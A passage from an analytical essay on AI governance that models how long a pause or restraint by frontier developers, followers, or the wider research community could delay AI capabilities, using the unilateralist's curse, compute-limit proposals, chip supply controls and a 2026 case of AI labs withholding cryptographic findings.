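| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2×10^20 | 24 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to balance model size and data) | 2022 | 1.05×10^23 | 11 years |
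| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85×10^23 | 41 years |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One method for dividing a training run among many chips was tested briefly on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

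Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if every project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Innovations are requiring more computation, however. Excluding those that needed almost none, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which is far beyond a university group with four GPUs but still a small fraction of what a frontier model takes.

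Barnett classifies 29 of the innovations as coming from companies and seven from universities. Six of the seven university innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP. The sample favors companies, since developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek itself had developed five of the 17 innovations it used. Epoch AI points out that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. But the transformer experiments were so small that Google's computing power can't have been the main reason it developed the transformer first. Talented staff seem a more likely explanation.

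The study has some large gaps. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often leaves out the much larger runs that later confirm it. The study also omits the secret methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Barnett's figures therefore understate the compute that researchers used, though researchers with less compute might have managed with less. He also counts all innovations equally, so the half that would survive a compute limit could be the more or less important half.

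Later work suggests that a few innovations matter far more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the savings from some algorithms grow with the size of the training run. For example, if an algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^20 FLOP, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in scale, the algorithm would cut the compute needed by a factor of 64 at 10^25 FLOP. The paper estimates that better algorithms made frontier developers tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained little more from algorithms than from better hardware. According to the *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the other innovations tested had small effects that did not depend on scale, and together contributed less than 10% of the total improvement.

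Multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that saves memory, is a good example. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how researchers first tested it on small models, where memory mattered little and the benefit hardly showed. It became important only when models grew. A small group can find such an idea but be unable to see how good it is, and the companies with the largest computers then gain the most from it. This also makes the earlier calculation, in which costs fall by a factor of 4.5 a year for everyone, less reliable.

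*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress has mostly favored large scales. That seems a little too strong, because the 10% figure depends on extrapolating to the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimates that algorithms help equally at every scale, but discusses the alternative.

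These findings are more compatible with Barnett's than they seem. The transformer took little compute to invent, and it is also one of the innovations that help most at large scale. The disagreement is about future discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that limits on compute would make the best ideas harder to recognize as well as to use, whereas Barnett expects researchers short of chips to run smaller experiments and look for different ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers the opposite restriction, a limit on new algorithms. If much of the past improvement came from running known algorithms at larger scales, such a limit would do little unless compute were also limited.

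### Followers have always had someone to follow

Every lag measured so far has been behind a leader that kept advancing. The followers could train on its latest outputs, hire its staff and see which approaches had worked. If the leaders stopped, the followers would probably still reach the level the leaders had already achieved. With a gap of eight points and progress of 14 points a year, that would take about seven months. The measured lags don't show how fast the followers would progress after that.

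If the leaders stopped advancing, the companies behind them might slow down a great deal, because nobody ahead of them would be producing better training data or showing which expensive experiments were worth running, and they would have to pay for the failures themselves. But they might slow down only a little. A company that can copy cheaply has little reason to explore, so its current spending on original research may be weak evidence of what it could do. DeepSeek has already developed several important methods of its own.

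Few followers are known to have overtaken a leader. Google did when Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1, but Google has about as much computing power as OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Nobody has yet seen how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power performs at the frontier when there is no one ahead to learn from.

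## Which layer's restraint would make a difference?

Whose restraint would make a difference depends on what the restraint is meant to prevent. Fewer than ten companies could train a model well beyond today's best, but tens of thousands of people could publish a better training method.

| Act | Who could do it | Whose refusal would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | Frontier developers and a few other companies with enough chips | All of them together, or the owners of the chips |
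| Releasing a model's weights | The model's developer | That developer, for one model; every developer at the same level, for the capability |
| Publishing a method | Anyone who finds it | Everyone who finds it |
| Disclosing a dangerous finding | Anyone who knows it or can work it out | All of them |

If one frontier developer refuses to train a larger model, the others can carry on. Chip owners could stop some developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware.

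A developer can keep a model's weights private without other developers' cooperation, unless somebody steals or leaks them. Keeping the capability out of public hands is harder, because developers that reach it months later must also keep their weights private. Developers also change their policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, and the company later moved toward closed ones. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Baidu moved in the other direction, giving up its commitment to closed models and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

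A finding can't be kept secret if outsiders can work it out. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Then staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to introduce a general problem with leaving such decisions to individuals.

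### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose that N people or organizations could each do something harmful, and that each does it with probability p, whatever the others do. They all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 41%. For 1,000 researchers with an independent 1% chance each, it is over 99.99%.

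To keep the overall chance down to 10%, five companies would each need a chance of no more than about 2%. A thousand researchers would each need about one in 9,500. The low estimate of the number of publishing researchers is 150,000, and they would each need about one in 1.4 million, which is an unrealistic standard for any profession.

The chance also rises with time. If each company has a 10% chance of acting per year, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the five will act within three years. The number of developers may also grow. Epoch AI finds that the yearly number of notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has risen by about 11% a year since 2010, though the trend is weak. If the number of developers grew that fast, five would become ten in under seven years, and the one-year chance that at least one acts would rise from 41% to 65%.

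Bostrom and colleagues show that this can happen even if everyone means well. In their model, each agent acts only if it thinks the benefits to everyone outweigh the harm, but its estimate contains a random error. If the act's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an agent will wrongly go ahead when its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four such agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. The most optimistic agent in effect decides for everyone, and in a larger group that agent is likely to overestimate the act's value by more. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

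Agents can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, though that doesn't help when the evidence itself is dangerous. Each agent can also require a higher estimate of an act's value before acting, in case it is the most optimistic member of the group. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, four agents should each act only on an estimate above 1, rather than above 0. In the example, this cuts the chance of the harmful act from 50% to 9%, while an act with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

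A majority vote does better still, if everyone abides by it. With five agents, the chance of the harmful act is 58% when each decides alone and 3% when they vote. If any single member can block an act, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will reject too many good ideas.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favor conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with his access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons.

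Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people treat the curse as a flaw affecting all agents, when rational ones can allow for it. They can, but only if they have a rough idea of how many others could act, which is hard to know in machine learning.

### When actors influence one another

The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but real developers do not. The leading American companies hire one another's staff and answer to the same government. If five companies always made the same choice, the chance that someone acts would be 10% instead of 41%. Institutions can have a similar effect. If 1,000 researchers worked in 20 laboratories, and each laboratory's director decided for everyone there and had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one laboratory went ahead would be 18%.

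Rivalry can instead raise the chance that a company goes ahead, because a company that expects others to go ahead has less reason to hold back. If that expectation raised each company's chance from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 83%. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to build superintelligence because he thought it would happen without him.

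### How long a delay would last

The probability formula suits acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous recipe. If others will reach a capability sooner or later anyway, it is more useful to ask how much time restraint would gain. The delay lasts until the quickest capable group outside the agreement gets there:

delay = time the quickest outsider needs − time the restrained group would have needed

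Who pauses therefore matters more than how many do. If OpenAI stopped alone, Anthropic or Google might reach the same point within weeks. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause, without enforcement elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

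The length of the delay also depends on whether the followers depend on the leaders to make progress. Suppose the leaders stop today, the best follower is six months behind, and the leaders would have reached some new capability in a year. If the best follower doesn't depend on the leaders, it continues at the same pace, matches today's best models in month 6, and reaches the new capability in month 18, six months later than the leaders would have.

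Followers who do depend on the leaders may also match today's best models in month 6, since they can still learn from those models. After that they have nobody to copy. If they advance at a third of the leaders' former speed, the remaining year of progress takes them three years. They arrive in month 42, which is 30 months late.

In general, if the leaders would have needed t months and the followers' later speed is a fraction s of the leaders':

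delay = lag + t × (1/s − 1)

With a lag of six months, this gives:

| Time the leaders would have needed | Delay at full speed | Delay at half speed | Delay at a third of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 30 months | 54 months |

Most of the measured lags are between three and seven months, but nobody has measured s. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that it is below 1. Overtaking a leader takes new ideas, and Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the computing power will find them faster. But it also notes that a shortage of chips pushes a company to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computation. A pause might also speed up the followers if researchers left the paused companies to join them.

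Leaders can also withhold their best models while continuing their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This restraint denies rivals some outputs they could train on, but the leader still has the capability.

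### Is it enough to restrain frontier developers?

Many proposals focus on the developers of the largest models. Scher and colleagues cite *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, as an example of the view that governments should tightly regulate and license AI development. Compute governance targets the same companies through their chips. For example, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the think tank Center for a New American Security, examines mechanisms built into the chips. The American and European laws that set compute thresholds likewise focus on the largest models.

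Rules that bind only the leading companies are practical, since a government can inspect five or ten companies, and each company's decision binds thousands of employees. They also fit the evidence on training, because few others have the chips. How much time the rules gain depends heavily on the followers' pace. They would gain about six months if followers kept up the leaders' pace, but could gain years if followers slowed to a third of it.

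The case is weaker for the other three acts, because a frontier developer cannot stop another company from releasing comparable weights or a university from publishing a method.

### Are the followers the binding constraint?

Scher and colleagues argue that if only cautious developers stop, the rest will continue toward superintelligence. On this view, how long restraint lasts depends on the developers just behind the leaders and on anyone who releases model weights.

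The spread of hacking abilities supports this. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but within about five months Z.ai had made similar abilities available to everyone by releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

But Z.ai could not have kept the ability from the public for long by itself. If each of the six Chinese companies that regularly release significant models had a 50% chance of releasing comparable weights within a year, and they decided independently, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them would do so. The whole group of followers would therefore have to hold back, and that group is larger than the group of leaders and harder to bring into one agreement. Most followers also have an interest in continuing to release weights, since that is how they win users and influence.

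The leaders still affect what the followers can release. If a follower made part of its progress by using a leader's outputs, the weights it can publish depend partly on the leader's earlier decision to sell access. Restraint by either could lengthen the delay but would not make it permanent.

### Would ordinary research have to stop too?

Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement goes furthest. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that advances general AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

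They call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea. Their reason for proposing one is that better algorithms would undo a limit on computing power. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the power of a 10^24 FLOP run would need only 10^22 FLOP after:

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can do 10^22 operations in about a week. So in a little over four years, a small unmonitored cluster could match the largest runs that the agreement allowed at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is 1.8 years of progress at the usual rate. Approaches other than deep learning might need far less computing power.

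Barnett, who also worked on the proposal, reached a compatible conclusion in his study of past innovations. The evidence that the most valuable algorithms help mainly at large scale points the other way, because nobody could fully use those algorithms under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The threefold rate could therefore be too high for small runs, in which case the agreement would last longer than 4.2 years even without a research ban.

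Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would ban. They are a small part of the field, but far too many for voluntary restraint to work. If 10,000 people each had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the ban in a year, the chance of at least one violation would be over 99.99%. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on law, with interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers to check that people obey it. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods.

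The plan could survive a single violation, though. In the same example, about ten people would break the ban each year, and ten people working in secret would probably find much less than thousands working openly. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the period would lengthen from 4.2 years to 11.4. A limit on research that a few people break can still gain time when the harm builds up gradually. It fails when one discovery is enough to cause the harm, and Scher and colleagues worry particularly about a breakthrough that comes without warning.

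The agreement would mean giving up useful AI and creating powers to track researchers that a government could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think the alternative could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### Chips and defenses instead

If restraint wouldn't hold in any layer of researchers, governments could concentrate on the supply of chips, which depends on only a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Unlike any group of researchers, TSMC or ASML could stop most new production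 by refusing to take part, although China is developing its own supply chain.

Controls on new chips don't affect the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If a country hid 20,000 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025, those chips would pass that threshold in about 14 hours at the speed the paper assumes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Twenty sites of 1,000 chips each might therefore escape detection, though splitting a training run between distant sites would slow it down.

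Their plan would also track existing chips, and inspectors would need physical access at first. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that ideal mechanisms built into chips would take two to five years to develop, though cruder ones might be ready in months. None of this would help against a model whose weights are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Other people would put the effort into society's defenses. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an August 2026 open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The companies called for collective action to strengthen defenses, particularly for critical infrastructure.

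Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker so strongly that defense is infeasible. Even where defenders could eventually win, as in cybersecurity, attackers may get capable AI before anyone has secured every important system.

This is more a reason to combine defenses with delay than an argument against defenses. The months when only trusted defenders had Mythos Preview would have helped much less if nobody had been looking for flaws to fix. They would also have helped less against a danger with no available fix.

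### The cryptography case

In late 2026, the leading companies and the US government faced a version of this problem in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers.

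The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that it was unclear whether all of them did. But a Reuters story of December 7, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The story reports that Google stopped such work in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

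The joint statement does not mention a pause, and in it the companies defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both accounts could be true if the companies stopped developing new attacks but kept checking what each new model could do. Anthropic also published research on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum schemes. If its work had been on hold since October, it had either finished that research earlier or agreed to a narrower pause.

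Anthropic withheld only some of its results. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Those attacks affected no system in use. The company withheld the later findings, which concern cryptography that people rely on.

The case supports the view that frontier developers matter most for a finding of this kind. Only two companies have said they found the weaknesses, and VandeHei describes similar but lesser progress at Google. The government could reach all three in private, and the finding stayed secret for months. The government's involvement also made the companies' choices less independent, which should make any one of them less likely to go ahead alone. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models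 and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, a single agency already has some power over what several American companies release.

The case also shows why such restraint may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third with similar models could probably do it too. The public warning on December 2 revealed that there were weaknesses to find, even though it left out the method. VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work.

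In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag the companies' public models by six to seven months. If the companies' unreleased models were about three months ahead of their public ones, an open-weight model might be able to find the same weaknesses roughly nine or ten months after the unreleased models did. VandeHei dates the private talks to the summer, so that would be around the middle of 2027. The gap could be longer in cryptography. By VandeHei's account, the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the followers have less of it.

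Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than over several years. On that rough timetable, a delay until mid-2027 would give them just enough time, but organizations that move more slowly would need longer.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, opposes slowing the research. She is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure, with time to repair affected systems, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument does not depend on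 that.

Her argument shows that secrecy is unlikely to be permanent, but a temporary delay can still help by giving people time to replace vulnerable systems. Her stronger point is that a pause also stops defenders from learning what is weak. A pause gives adversaries an advantage if they would make the discoveries at the same speed anyway, but it leaves them less to take if they would mostly steal or copy the companies' work. As with training, the disagreement is about how much followers depend on leaders.

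According to the Reuters sources, the NSA was also considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish how widely the rules would apply. In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and failed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work should proceed. Companies that already need the government's goodwill may accept such rules more readily than academic mathematicians, who can publish anywhere.

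### What the wider community could do

The hundreds of thousands of researchers outside the leading companies cannot stop a large training run by declining to take part, but they can affect how long a pause would last. If frontier developers paused, the developers behind them would no longer have a leader to copy and would probably rely more on published research, so limiting publication could lengthen the pause. The limit would have less effect if the leaders continued, because they have many researchers and unpublished methods of their own.

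Norms can also lower the chance that any one person acts. If a strong norm cut each researcher's chance of publishing a dangerous result from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 researchers would publish it would fall from nearly 100% to about 10%. Bostrom and colleagues point to a norm from the early 2000s. After two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice on those that contained it. The rule had no legal force. Machine learning conferences could screen papers similarly, although authors can post a preprint before review.

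Secrets are harder to keep in a large community, which makes a limit easier to enforce. Suppose that 50 people know about a prohibited training run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 92%. The same formula makes voluntary restraint look hopeless in a large group. Scher and colleagues' plan relies partly on whistleblowers. A company could reduce the risk of being reported by telling fewer employees or giving more of the work to AI agents, so protecting whistleblowers may matter more as research teams shrink.

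The wider community also has a claim to take part in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among only those able to act could be skewed, because some people chose not to develop the ability, thinking its use would be harmful. The companies that can train frontier models have all chosen to build them, so a vote among those companies alone would probably leave out many researchers who chose other work because they considered building such models too dangerous.
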